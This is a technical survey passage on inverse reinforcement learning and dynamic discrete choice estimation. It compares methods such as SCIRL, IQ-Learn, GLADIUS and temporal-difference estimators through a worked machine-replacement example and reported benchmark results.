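In ordinary reinforcement learning the reward is known and the task is to find a good policy. Soft Q-learning, which Haarnoja and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, does this for the planning problem with an entropy bonus. In its simplest form, the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$, arrives in $s'$, and updates

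$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[r + \beta\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s',a')} - Q(s,a)\Big]$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size. The update moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation, with one observed next state in place of the average over all of them, so the learner never needs the transition probabilities. The softmax policy gives every action some chance, which means the learner keeps trying actions that currently look poor. Haarnoja and colleagues represented $Q$ by a neural network trained on stored experience. They designed the method for continuous actions, where the sum inside the logarithm becomes an integral that has to be estimated from samples.

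Soft Q-learning starts with rewards and ends with a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning goes the other way, starting from the same identity as before:

$$\log\pi(a|s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

In reinforcement learning, the right-hand side is known as the advantage of the action. Economists know the same equation as the Hotz–Miller inversion for Gumbel shocks, which leaves the state's overall level $V(s)$ open. If we put any function $h(s)$ in place of the unknown $V(s)$, the soft Bellman equation returns the reward

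$$r_h(s,a) = \log\pi(a|s) + h(s) - \beta\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,h(s')$$

All of these rewards lead to the same behaviour in the given environment. Changing $h$ is called potential shaping. The simplest choice is $h=0$, which makes the reward of each action the logarithm of its probability. In the machine example, replacing a good machine would then have a reward of $\log 0.1 = -2.303$ and replacing a worn one $\log 0.4 = -0.916$. An owner with these rewards would replace machines at the observed rates, although the true reward is −2.821 in both cases.

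So any method that avoids planning by inverting the choice probabilities must still choose $h$. The two-step estimator chooses it by assuming known features or an anchor action. Three machine learning methods choose it in other ways or leave the level partly undetermined.

### Reward inference as classification

A classifier that predicts actions from states can imitate an expert but says nothing about what the expert wants. Klein, Geist and colleagues (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification*, made such a classifier return a reward by changing its inputs. Their algorithm, SCIRL, has three steps:

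1. Estimate the expert's feature expectations $\mu_k(s,a)$, which are the same as the two-step estimator's discounted features.
2. Train a classifier that gives each action the score $\sum_k\theta_k\mu_k(s,a)$ and predicts the action with the highest score.
3. Use the trained weights $\theta$ as reward weights.

Klein and colleagues let the reward depend only on the state, but the same algebra works if it also depends on features of actions. Their method allows any classifier with linear scores. They used a large-margin classifier, which is trained to score the expert's action above every other action by a fixed amount. Replacing that classifier with a multinomial logit and adding the discounted future shocks would give exactly the two-step estimator.

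Klein and colleagues left out the shocks because they assumed that the expert always takes the same action in the same state. This assumption fits the machine's owner poorly, since the most accurate rule of this kind for the 1,700 machine-periods is never to replace the machine, which misclassifies all 440 replacements. A logit classifier would use the choice frequencies, but without the shock term it estimates $R = 2.98$ and $c = 1.01$ instead of 2.82 and 1.17.

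The guarantee for SCIRL limits how suboptimal the expert can look under the recovered reward. Averaged over the states the expert visits, the shortfall in value is at most

$$\frac{C}{1-\beta}\Big(\epsilon_\mu + \epsilon_c\,\frac{2\beta\,r_{\max}}{1-\beta}\Big)$$

where $\epsilon_c$ is the share of misclassified actions, $\epsilon_\mu$ reflects errors in the estimated feature expectations, $r_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward, and $C$, which is at least 1, measures how far other policies could stray from the expert's usual states. The bound is weak for patient experts. At a discount factor of 0.99, with rewards between −1 and 1, misclassifying 1 per cent of actions already allows a shortfall of 198, when no policy can fall short by more than 200.

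Without a transition model, the analyst can estimate the feature expectations from sampled transitions, but the samples must include actions the expert would not take. For records that contain only expert actions, Klein and colleagues suggest assuming that a different action $a'$ merely delays the expert's action $a$ by one period, so $\mu(s,a') = \beta\mu(s,a)$. They report good results in a driving simulator. However, under this assumption the expert's action scores highest whenever its score is positive, so the classifier learns to give high value to the places the expert goes but learns nothing about what was wrong with the rejected actions.

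*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification And A Few Regressions* (van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut, 2025) also reduces the problem to standard prediction tasks, in the maximum-entropy and Gumbel-shock models.

### Searching over the soft Q

Finding the soft Q of a given reward takes planning, but any $Q$ determines a reward directly:

$$r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \beta\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V_Q(s'), \qquad V_Q(s) = \log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$$

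Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, therefore search over $Q$. They start from a problem with two nested parts, in which one part looks for a reward that favours the expert over every other policy, and the other finds the best policy for that reward. Once $Q$ is fixed, the best policy is simply its softmax, and the inner problem disappears. What remains is to maximise

$$E\big[r_Q(s,a)\big] - (1-\beta)\,E\big[V_Q(s_0)\big] - E\big[\psi(r_Q(s,a))\big]$$

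The first and last averages are over the expert's discounted state-action visits, and $\psi$ is a penalty on the reward, such as a multiple of its square. The algorithm adjusts $Q$ by gradient steps on this objective, using observed transitions in place of the average over next states, and then computes the reward from the final $Q$. The objective is concave in $Q$ when $Q$ is a table, but not in general in the weights of a neural network. Garg and colleagues needed fewer than 15 lines of code to turn an existing soft Q-learning program into IQ-Learn.

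Kang shows that the first two terms reduce to the average of $\log\pi_Q(a|s)$, because the future values in $r_Q$ cancel against the starting value along the expert's path, leaving $E[Q(s,a) - V_Q(s)]$. Without the penalty, IQ-Learn therefore fits a softmax policy to the observed actions and does not determine the level of $Q$ in each state. Only the penalty selects the reward from among those related by potential shaping.

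In the machine example, suppose the squared penalty is light enough that the fitted replacement rates still match the observed ones, and suppose the expert's visits follow the state frequencies of the 1,700 periods. Among the rewards that produce those replacement rates, the penalty then selects the one with the smallest average square.

| Action | True reward | Reward at $h=0$ | Reward chosen by a light squared penalty |
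|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a good machine | 0 | −0.105 | 0.128 |
| Replace a good machine | −2.821 | −2.303 | −1.822 |
| Keep a worn machine | −1.168 | −0.511 | 0.024 |
| Replace a worn machine | −2.821 | −0.916 | 0.112 |

All three rewards imply replacement rates of 10 and 40 per cent, but in the last column the reward for replacing a worn machine is slightly positive, and the owner is better off with a worn machine than with a good one. Garg and colleagues report that their learned rewards correlate highly with the true rewards on standard benchmarks. That is encouraging for those tasks, but correlation is a weak test, since even the reward in the last column has a correlation of 0.54 with the true reward. If the analyst instead assumed that keeping a good machine costs nothing and that replacement costs the same in both states, the same $Q$ differences would give the right costs.

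With continuous actions, the log-sum-exp is hard to compute, so Garg and colleagues train a separate policy alongside $Q$. This brings back some of the policy optimisation that the change of variables removed, but the method updates the policy and $Q$ together and never solves a full planning problem for each reward.

### Solving for rewards state by state

Kalweit, Werling and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints*, work backwards through the decision problem. Their inverse action-value iteration first estimates the action probabilities and then, starting from the terminal states, computes for each action

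$$\eta(s,a) = \log\pi(a|s) - \beta\,(\text{value of the best action in the next state})$$

It then solves a small system of linear equations for the rewards in that state, adds the discounted future value to get $Q$, and moves back to the preceding states. If the problem ends and never revisits a state, one pass is enough. Otherwise, as in the machine example, the algorithm repeats the sweep until the values converge. It solves one planning problem in total, finding the rewards and values together.

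The equations require $r(s,a) - \eta(s,a)$ to equal its average over the other actions in the same state. This holds whenever the difference is the same for every action, whatever its size. Kalweit and colleagues prove that a solution always exists and state that the method can recover the true reward, but the equations leave this shared difference undetermined in each state. The solver's choice for one state also affects the rewards inferred in earlier states, because it changes the value of reaching that state.

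Using the best action's value instead of the log-sum-exp is another difference from the soft Bellman equation. This assumes the person chooses at random among actions now but expects perfect choices later. For the machine, it gives $R = 3.00$ and $c = 0.99$, even with the correct restrictions on the rewards. The error comes from ignoring the value of being able to respond to future shocks, which is larger for a worn machine because the actions are closer in value.

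A sampling version, inverse Q-learning, updates the future values and rewards from observed transitions and needs no transition model. Kalweit and colleagues also added hard constraints that the demonstrators did not follow. In a traffic simulator, they inferred a reward from unconstrained driving and used it to learn lane changes that satisfy the constraints. Simply copying the drivers' policy could not achieve this.

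| Method | Separate first stage | Transitions | Planning | What fixes the reward's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum causal entropy | None for the policy | Needs a model | Solves the problem for every trial reward | Assumed features |
| Two-step estimator | CCPs and transitions | Needs a model or simulated paths | None | Assumed features or an anchor action |
| SCIRL | Expert feature expectations | Needs a model or samples | None | Assumed features and the classifier's margin |
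| IQ-Learn | None | Uses samples | None with discrete actions | The penalty |
| Inverse action-value iteration | Action probabilities | Needs a model; samples in the Q-learning version | Solves one problem | The linear solver |

### Adversarial methods

Adversarial methods keep the inner loop that these methods remove. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, a network called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's state-action pairs from those of a trial policy. Reinforcement learning then changes the policy to make the two harder to tell apart, and both steps repeat. If the pairs become indistinguishable, the discriminator assigns a probability of one half to every pair and contains no information about the reward.

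Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), by Justin Fu and colleagues, builds a reward into the discriminator. The discriminator gives a probability of $e^f/(e^f+\pi(a|s))$ that a state-action pair came from the expert, where $f = g(s,a) + \beta h(s') - h(s)$. The term $g$ is meant to be the reward, and $h$ is meant to absorb potential shaping. At an exact solution, $f$ equals $\log\pi(a|s)$ for the expert's policy. Kang points out that the Hotz–Miller inversion takes this same information directly from the choice probabilities. Separating $g$ from $h$ still requires strong assumptions, including a reward that depends only on the state and deterministic transitions.

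Both methods require running new policies in the real environment or a simulator, so a fixed record of past choices is not enough. But they work without a table of states or an explicit model of the transitions, so they can be used for tasks such as controlling a walking robot.

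## What replaces the tables when there are too many states?

The two-step estimator requires only a fixed record of past choices, but both steps fail when the states are continuous or very numerous.

If the record gives each bus's exact mileage, hardly any state appears twice, so the observed frequency of each action in a state is almost always 0 or 1. Sorting the states into bins works for one variable but not for many. Five variables with ten levels each make 100,000 states, so a record of 6,000 choices leaves at least 94 per cent of them unobserved. The matrix $I-\beta F$ also soon becomes too large to invert. Wider bins ease both problems, but they group quite different situations together.

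Researchers have therefore turned both steps into prediction problems. For the policy, the analyst trains a classifier, such as a logit model or a neural network, to predict the action from the state, and uses its predicted probabilities as the CCPs. For the future, the analyst uses the fact that the discounted features $z_k$ and the shock term $z_0$ satisfy

$$z_k(s,a) = \phi_k(s,a) + \beta\,E\big[z_k(s',a')\,|\,s,a\big], \qquad z_0(s,a) = \beta\,E\big[z_0(s',a')-\log\pi(a'|s')\,|\,s,a\big]$$

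where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the person takes there. Regression estimates exactly this kind of conditional average, and the record already contains the $s'$ and $a'$ that followed each $s$ and $a$. The analyst therefore doesn't need transition probabilities. The difficulty is that the unknown function appears on both sides.

### Temporal-difference estimation

Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025), in *Temporal-Difference Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, solve these equations with a standard technique from reinforcement learning. They approximate each discounted feature by a weighted sum $b(s,a)^\top\omega$ of known basis functions, such as powers and products of the state variables. For any weights $\omega$, each observed transition then has a temporal-difference error:

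$$\delta = \phi_k(s,a) + \beta\,b(s',a')^\top\omega - b(s,a)^\top\omega$$

It seems natural to choose the weights that minimise the average of $\delta^2$, but this gives the wrong answer when transitions are random. For a given state and action,

$$E[\delta^2\,|\,s,a] = \big(E[\delta\,|\,s,a]\big)^2 + \beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}\big(b(s',a')^\top\omega\,|\,s,a\big)$$

The analyst wants to eliminate only the first term, because the second comes from chance and remains even when the function is exactly right. Minimising the sum also pushes down the second term, which favours functions that vary too little between the possible next states. If the data contained two independent next states from the same starting point, the analyst could multiply their two errors together, and the product would average to the first term alone. But a record of continuous states contains only one next state for each starting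 point. Researchers call this problem double-sampling bias.

Adusumilli and Eckardt avoid it by requiring the error to be uncorrelated with every basis function, which gives a formula much like ordinary least squares:

$$\hat\omega = \Big[\sum_t b_t\,(b_t-\beta\,b_{t+1})^\top\Big]^{-1}\sum_t b_t\,\phi_k(s_t,a_t)$$

where $b_t$ is short for $b(s_t,a_t)$. The matrix has one row per basis function, which meant 16 or 17 rows in their main test. For the shock term, the analyst replaces $\phi_k(s_t,a_t)$ by $-\beta\log\hat\pi(a_{t+1}|s_{t+1})$. The last step is the same logit regression as before.

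If the basis has a separate indicator for every state and action, the formula gives the same results as counting and inverting the full matrix. In the machine example, it gives 2.320 discounted replacements after keeping a good machine and 2.476 after keeping a worn one. A smaller basis must still capture the differences that matter to the person. With indicators for the action alone, the formula gives 2.37 in both cases, and the logit can no longer explain why the owner replaces worn machines more often.

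The theory requires bounded features, basis functions that do not duplicate each other, and data from the person's long-run behaviour. For splines and polynomials, the error in a discounted feature is then at most of the order

$$\frac{1}{1-\beta}\Big(\frac{k}{\sqrt n} + k^{-r/d}\Big)$$

where $k$ is the number of basis functions, $n$ the number of people, $d$ the number of state variables, and $r$ the number of times one can differentiate the true function. With $r=2$ and one state variable, halving the second term takes 1.4 times as many basis functions. With ten state variables it takes 32 times as many, and each extra function adds noise through the first term. The curse of dimensionality is weaker here than in a table, but it now affects the amount of data needed as well as the computing time.

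### Repeated regressions

Adusumilli and Eckardt's second method, approximate value iteration, works with more flexible predictors. The analyst starts with a guess for $z_k$, computes $\phi_k(s,a)+\beta z_k(s',a')$ for each observation, and trains a random forest, neural network or other predictor to predict this number from $s$ and $a$. The predictions become the next guess. The target stays fixed during each regression, so there is no double-sampling bias. After $J-1$ regressions, the expected error is at most

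$$\frac{C\,n^{-c}}{1-\beta} + M\beta^{J-1}$$

where $M$ is the error of the initial guess and $Cn^{-c}$ bounds the error of a single regression. The recommended default is $J=20$. At a discount factor of 0.95, the bound still allows 38 per cent of the initial error to remain. The actual error is often smaller, because differences between states fade as people move around, and an error that is the same for every state and action cancels in the softmax.

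Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, classify this iteration as unstable because similar methods can diverge even with unlimited data. Suppose, for example, that there are two states, both of which lead to the second, and that all rewards are zero, so the true values are zero. The analyst models the values as $w$ and $2w$ and fits $w$ by least squares to equal numbers of observations from each state. Each regression multiplies $w$ by $6\beta/5$, where $\beta$ is the discount factor. When $\beta = 0.9$, the multiplier is 1.08, so any initial error grows without limit.

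This model is realisable, meaning it contains the true values (at $w=0$). But it is not complete, meaning that updating a function in the model doesn't always give another function in the model. Here the update gives both states the value $2\beta w$, which the model cannot represent unless $w=0$. Adusumilli and Eckardt rule out such cases by assuming that every update gives a smooth function and that the predictor can learn any such function at the rate $n^{-c}$. This is plausible for a flexible predictor with plenty of data, but hard to check. Their least-squares method avoids the problem by using data from the person's long-run behaviour. In the example, nearly all such data would come from the second state, and each regression would shrink $w$ by the factor $\beta$.

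### Tests on market entry

Adusumilli and Eckardt tested both methods on a simulated firm that decides each period whether to operate in a market. Its profit depends on five exogenous variables and seven unknown parameters. They simulated 1,000 data sets, each with 3,000 firms over two periods, using a discount factor of 0.95. The simulated variables had six levels each, giving 15,552 states, but the new methods treated them as continuous.

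| Method | Total mean squared error | Seconds per estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal-difference least squares | 0.090 | 0.33 |
| Repeated regressions with random forests | 0.067 | 44.69 |
| Euler-equation method | 0.068 | 0.99 |
| CCP estimator with binned states | 1.109 | 0.94 |

The Euler-equation method, by Victor Aguirregabiria and Arvind Magesan, did about as well as random forests in a fraction of the time, but the version tested applies only when the person's choices affect no state variable except the record of their last action. The binned estimator did badly because its bins were very coarse. The researchers split each variable at its median, and even then had to merge two variables because some bins were empty.

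Adusumilli and Eckardt also simulated a market with five competing firms. The usual methods average over everything a firm's rivals might do, but the least-squares formula doesn't need this step because the observed transitions already reflect the rivals' actions. The parameter for the strength of competition had a true value of 1. With 1,000 markets, the average estimate was 0.90 using second-order polynomials as the basis and 0.51 using fourth-order ones. With 3,000 markets, the estimates were 0.96 and 0.82. The larger basis therefore underestimated this parameter by almost half in the smaller sample, although Adusumilli and Eckardt conclude that the choice of basis has only a small effect. Cross-validation, which compares temporal-difference errors on held-out data, correctly selected the second-order polynomials.

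### Learning along simulated paths

Some problems have a good transition model and a finite table of states that is simply very large. Hotz and colleagues' simulation method can handle these, but it uses each simulated path to value only the state and action at its start. Khwaja and Srivastava (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Computationally Efficient Conditional Choice Simulation Estimation*, update the value of every state and action along the path except the last. For a trial reward, each simulated step changes the stored value by

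$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[r_\theta(s,a) + \beta\big(Q(s',a') - \log\hat\pi(a'|s')\big) - Q(s,a)\Big]$$

The next action $a'$ comes from the estimated CCPs. The update uses the stored value of the next state-action pair, so it can run before the path ends. An outer loop then searches for the reward whose predicted CCPs are closest to the estimated ones. The method still needs a value for every state-action pair and an estimate of the transitions, so it doesn't solve the problem of continuous states.

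Khwaja and Srivastava first tested their method on a machine with five states, a true replacement cost of 4 and a discount factor of 0.9. With paths of 10 periods, the typical error in the estimated replacement cost was 0.005, compared with 0.091 for ordinary forward simulation. Ordinary simulation needed paths of 50 periods to match this accuracy and took about ten times as long. Another version of their method treated each later point on a path as the start of a new, shorter path, without using stored values. With 10-period paths, this version estimated the replacement cost at 2.90 because many of the shorter paths ended too soon.

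The larger tests simulated a consumer who orders recipes and builds up stocks of salt, sugar and saturated fat. The eight versions had between 3,891 and 5.77 million combinations of state and action. In seven of them, the new method with 5-period paths was 6 to 14 times faster than ordinary simulation with 50-period paths, with broadly similar accuracy. In the largest version, the new method took 7.6 hours, while ordinary simulation with 50-period paths exceeded the cluster's 24-hour limit. With a discount factor of 0.995 in the smallest version, the new method with 10-period paths was about 77 times faster than ordinary simulation with 500-period paths, and more accurate for four of the five parameters.

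These tests are unusually favourable to simulation because the current state and action fully determine the next state. At the true reward, $Q(s',a')-\log\pi(a'|s')$ equals $V(s')$ for every action, so the update has almost no random error. The comparison therefore mainly measures the error from cutting paths short. With random transitions, the fixed step size of $\alpha=0.5$ would keep the values fluctuating.

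Both methods also recomputed the values for every trial reward. In the recipe model, this happened between about 125 and 440 times per estimation. The unknown part of the reward in that model is linear in its parameters, so the analyst could instead apply the same updates to the discounted features once and then run a logit regression.

### From policy to Q to reward

The methods so far assume known features and estimate their weights. If the analyst doesn't know which features matter, an anchor action can fix the reward instead. Sinong Geng and colleagues proposed this in 2020 under the name DeepPQR, short for "policy to Q to reward". It has three stages:

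1. Train a model to predict the policy.
2. Use the transitions that followed the anchor action to estimate its soft Q by repeated regression. The log-ratios of the CCPs then give the soft Q of every other action.
3. Estimate the average value of the next state by regression and subtract it, discounted, from the soft Q to get the reward.

The second stage uses only part of the data, which is a problem if people rarely take the anchor action. Van der Laan and colleagues present a more general method, GenPQR, that learns from all the transitions. It assumes that some weighted average of the rewards in each state is known, $\sum_a\mu(a|s)\,r(s,a)=g(s)$. An anchor action is the case where $\mu$ puts all its weight on one action. The analyst then finds the function $q$ that satisfies

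$$q(s,a) = \log\pi(a|s) - g(s) + \beta\,E\Big[\sum_{a'}\mu(a'|s')\,q(s',a')\,\Big|\,s,a\Big]$$

and calculates the reward as $r(s,a)=q(s,a)-\sum_{a'}\mu(a'|s)q(s,a')+g(s)$.

This works because substituting the equation for $q$ into the reward formula gives $\log\pi(a|s)+h(s)-\beta E[h(s')|s,a]$, where $h(s)=-\sum_a\mu(a|s)q(s,a)$. This is one of the rewards that potential shaping allows. Averaging the reward formula with weights $\mu$ gives $g(s)$, as required.

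For the machine, suppose the analyst knows that replacement costs 2.821 in both states and uses it as the anchor:

| State and action | Log of the CCP | $q$ | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a good machine | −0.105 | 8.006 | 0 |
| Replace a good machine | −2.303 | 5.185 | −2.821 |
| Keep a worn machine | −0.511 | 8.224 | −1.168 |
| Replace a worn machine | −0.916 | 6.571 | −2.821 |

With many states, the analyst estimates $q$ by repeated regression, much as in Adusumilli and Eckardt's second method, but the target averages over next actions with the weights $\mu$ instead of using the action the person took.

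Leaving out logarithmic factors, van der Laan and colleagues bound the typical error in the reward by a multiple of

$$\frac{\sqrt{C_{\mu/\pi}\,C_{\text{cov}}}}{1-\beta}\Big(\varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{d_q}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{d_\pi}{p\,n}}\Big)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures how far the regression model is from completeness, $d_q$ and $d_\pi$ measure the complexity of the models for $q$ and the policy, and $p$ is a lower bound on the choice probabilities. If the probability of replacing an engine is as low as 0.03 per cent, as in Hotz and colleagues' simulations, the factor $1/\sqrt p$ is about 58.

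The two constants $C$ measure how well the data cover the actions and states that matter under $\mu$. $C_{\mu/\pi}$ is the largest ratio of $\mu(a|s)$ to $\pi(a|s)$, which is 10 when replacement is the anchor because the owner replaces only a tenth of good machines. $C_{\text{cov}}$ also compares the recorded states with those that would arise if the owner always followed $\mu$. An owner who replaced the machine every period would never have a worn one, so $C_{\text{cov}}$ is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. The calculation in the table is still exact, so the coverage condition is sufficient for accuracy but not necessary.

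Van der Laan and colleagues compared DeepPQR and GenPQR on a simulated problem with five continuous state variables, five actions, nearly deterministic transitions and a discount factor of 0.9. They ran each setting with 100 random seeds and gave both methods the same estimated policy. With 200 ten-step paths and a rare anchor action, the mean squared error in the reward was 2.60 for DeepPQR and 0.91 for GenPQR. With 2,500 paths and a more common anchor, the errors were 0.70 and 0.60. With 40 actions, DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

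A second data set can replace the anchor. For example, one hospital database might record patients' conditions and treatments, while another records conditions and outcomes but not treatments. If both come from patients treated under the same policy, and the outcome measures the reward plus noise, the second data set gives the average reward in each state. In a simulation with 20 actions, adding 5,000 such paths reduced GenPQR's error from 0.443 to 0.210.

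GenPQR's error depended heavily on the prediction method. With 1,000 paths, the error was 0.37 with a plain classifier for the policy and a neural network for $q$, 0.63 when AIRL supplied the policy, and 1.07 when boosted trees estimated $q$. The trees may have done worse partly because they stopped too early. At a discount factor of 0.9, up to 66 per cent of the initial error in $q$ can remain after the four rounds the trees ran, compared with up to 43 per cent after the neural network's eight.

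### Fitting choices and values together

Kang and colleagues' method, GLADIUS, trains one network for the soft Q without a separate first stage. The soft Q must predict the observed choices and satisfy the soft Bellman equation for an anchor action $a^*$. The analyst can't check the equation for other actions because their rewards are unknown. IQ-Learn also searches over the soft Q, but it uses a penalty instead of an anchor.

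The Bellman part suffers from double-sampling bias. In the machine example, suppose the analyst knows the CCPs and the rewards for keeping a machine, and chooses $V(\text{good})$ and $V(\text{worn})$ to minimise the squared temporal-difference error over the periods when the owner kept the machine. The estimates are −3.37 and −3.91, but the true values are −5.18 and −6.57. The estimates imply a replacement cost of 2.64 for a good machine and 1.80 for a worn one, instead of 2.82 for both. More data of the same kind would not help. The bias arises because a good machine may or may not wear out, and the squared error is smaller when the estimated values of those two outcomes are closer together.

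GLADIUS removes the bias with a second network, $\zeta(s,a)$, which learns the average value of the next state. In its simplest form, the objective is

$$\min_Q\,\max_\zeta\; E\Big[-\log\pi_Q(a|s) + 1\{a=a^*\}\Big(\delta_Q^2 - \beta^2\big[V_Q(s')-\zeta(s,a)\big]^2\Big)\Big]$$

with $\delta_Q = r(s,a^*)+\beta V_Q(s')-Q(s,a^*)$. Because the last term has a minus sign, maximising over $\zeta$ is an ordinary regression of $V_Q(s')$ on the state and action. Once $\zeta$ equals the true average, this term subtracts exactly the variance that causes the bias. For keeping a good machine, at the correct values, the average of $\delta_Q^2$ is 0.389 and the subtracted term is also 0.389. If the second network has learned the averages for the other actions too, their rewards follow as $Q(s,a)-\beta\zeta(s,a)$.

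The algorithm alternates between a gradient step that improves $\zeta$ and one that improves $Q$. Kang and colleagues prove that it converges to the true soft Q, apart from statistical error, even though the problem need not be convex. The proof uses the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which for a function $f$ with minimum $f^*$ requires

$$\tfrac12\,\|\nabla f(x)\|^2 \ge m\,\big(f(x)-f^*\big) \quad\text{for some } m>0$$

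Under this condition, the gradient can be zero only at a global minimum, so the search can't get stuck anywhere else. Two functions can each satisfy the condition while their sum does not, but Kang and colleagues show that the sum of the choice and Bellman parts does.

The optimisation error shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$ after $T$ steps, so halving it takes 16 times as many steps. The statistical error shrinks like $N^{-1/2}$ with $N$ observations. The result requires a known anchor reward and a model that can represent the true soft Q, but it does not assume a linear reward or known transitions. For a neural network, the condition also requires that the gradient with respect to the weights is never zero while the predictions are still wrong, which is hard to verify.

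GLADIUS matched or beat the methods Kang and colleagues compared it with in simulations of Rust's bus-engine problem and a version of it with a very large state space. They count a method as scalable if it can handle $20^{10}$ states, about ten trillion.

Related estimators are closer to maximum likelihood. Luo and Sang (2024) approximate the model's solution with a sieve, a sum of basis functions whose number grows with the sample size. They fit the data while penalising departures from the model's equations. Nguyen (2025) uses neural networks in a likelihood-based estimator.

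### The cost of having no transition model

Temporal-difference estimation, GenPQR and GLADIUS learn from observed transitions without modelling them, which wastes information if the analyst has a correct and simple transition model. Adusumilli and Eckardt note that full inverse planning and NPL are more precise than their method when the transitions are known exactly. That advantage shrinks and eventually reverses as the transition model needs more parameters. Without a parametric model, errors in the estimated transitions slow the convergence of full inverse planning and NPL. Temporal-difference estimates still converge at the usual $n^{-1/2}$ rate if the analyst adds an orthogonal correction.

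The loss can be very small. With the 1,700 machine-periods, knowing the wear probability exactly would reduce the standard error of the replacement cost only from 0.168 to 0.167, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from having so few replacements. A wrong transition model can do more damage. Economists often assume that continuous variables follow a simple autoregression, and any error in that assumption carries over to the estimated reward.

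Predicting behaviour in new circumstances is harder without a transition model. Kang and colleagues suggest adding the inferred rewards to the recorded transitions and running offline reinforcement learning on them. This can predict how people would respond to a change in rewards, such as a discount coupon, but the transitions still reflect the old dynamics.

For example, suppose a manufacturer offers the machine's owner a model that wears out half as often. To predict how often the owner would replace it, the analyst has to supply the new transition probabilities and solve the planning problem once. With the costs inferred earlier and a wear probability of 0.25, the soft Bellman equation predicts that the owner would replace 8 per cent of good machines and 49 per cent of worn ones each period. Adusumilli and Eckardt argue that the disadvantage of their method is limited, since the analyst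 would need new transition probabilities for such a question anyway. But if only some of the dynamics change, the analyst still has to estimate the rest.

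## How much time is saved, and at what cost in data?

By the earlier operation counts, a two-step estimator with 5 actions and 10 features needs 6 to 91 times less computation than full inverse planning, depending on how many rewards the search tries. Measured speed-ups range from twofold to more than a hundredfold, but in one large test from 2026 the two-step estimator was no faster. Much of this variation comes from how researchers programmed the methods.

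### Early tests in simulated worlds

The main direct comparisons in machine learning date from 2017 and 2021 and use small simulated worlds in which the researchers know the true reward. Sharma and colleagues first tested the methods on a square grid where an agent walks past obstacles to a target, while a random wind sometimes pushes it into a neighbouring cell. They ran each method for 50 steps of the reward search. On a 32 × 32 grid, full inverse planning took 584 seconds and their CCP method took 271. On a 128 × 128 grid, the times were 15,062 and 3,119 seconds.

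Another experiment used Objectworld, a grid scattered with coloured objects. A cell has a positive reward if it is close to objects of two particular colours, a negative reward if it is close to only the first colour, and zero otherwise. A neural network has to learn this rule from the distances to objects of each colour. The CCP method was four to six times faster than full inverse planning on this task. In the ordinary grid, raising the discount factor made full inverse planning much slower, because value iteration then needs more sweeps, but it hardly changed the CCP method's running time.

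Sharma and colleagues had expected the CCP method to take about as long in total as solving the planning problem once. Over 50 search steps, that would have made it far more than five times faster. The actual speed-up was smaller, probably because their algorithm still runs a forward pass at every step.

Sanghvi and colleagues removed the forward pass as well and obtained larger speed-ups. Besides Objectworld, they used Mountain Car, a standard test in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They divided the car's position and velocity into 100 levels each. The table gives average training times in seconds; the Objectworld times are for four colours.

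| Problem | States | Full inverse planning | NPL | Two-step estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectworld, 16 × 16 | 256 | 32 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Objectworld, 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 472 | 30 | 11 |
| Objectworld, 64 × 64 | 4,096 | 10,699 | 341 | 104 |
| Mountain Car | 10,000 | 4,196 | 589 | 194 |

The two-step estimator was 103 times faster than full inverse planning on the largest Objectworld grid and 22 times faster on Mountain Car. NPL could have finished sooner than the table shows, because Sanghvi and colleagues ran it for ten rounds on Mountain Car even though they noticed that the policy stopped changing after three. Based on the average time for a later round, three rounds would have taken about 280 seconds.

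Both sets of tests included a 32 × 32 Objectworld with two colours. Full inverse planning took 9,116 seconds in 2017 and 639 seconds in 2021. The 2021 version was more than twice as fast as the 2017 CCP method, which took 1,580 seconds. The computers and stopping rules differed, so this comparison is weak evidence about the methods, but it shows that running time depends heavily on factors other than the method.

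### Measuring the quality of the answer

A fast method is useful only if the reward it finds is good. Sanghvi and colleagues measured this in four ways, with lower scores being better. We can calculate all four scores for the analyst who ignored the machine owner's concern for the future and inferred costs of $R = 2.197$ and $c = 1.792$, when the true costs are $R = 2.821$ and $c = 1.168$.

| Measure | Definition | Result for the wrong costs |
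|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | Minus the log-probability of the expert's choices under the fitted policy | 0.62 per period (0.51 at the true costs) |
| Expected value difference | True value lost by following the best policy for the inferred reward | 0 |
| Stochastic expected value difference | True value lost by following the fitted softmax policy | 1.02 |
| EPIC distance | Distance between the two rewards after removing potential shaping | 0.20 |

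The expected value difference is zero because the best fixed rule for both pairs of costs is to replace worn machines and keep good ones. This measure can therefore be zero even when the estimated running cost is 53 per cent too high. The stochastic version is above zero because the fitted policy replaces machines too often. Its value in the table compares that policy with the owner's actual one, starting from a good machine and leaving out the shocks.

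EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), introduced by Adam Gleave and colleagues in 2020, compares two rewards without computing a policy for either. It removes potential shaping from both rewards, computes the correlation $\rho$ between what remains, and returns $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which lies between 0 and 1. The result depends on the weights given to states and actions, which are all equal in the table.

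In Objectworld, the two-step estimator had a much lower EPIC distance than the other methods, although all the methods produced policies that performed about equally well. Sanghvi and colleagues see this as a limitation of EPIC, which can give different scores to rewards that lead to similar behaviour. But the rewards may also differ in ways that matter only in other environments.

### When demonstrations are scarce

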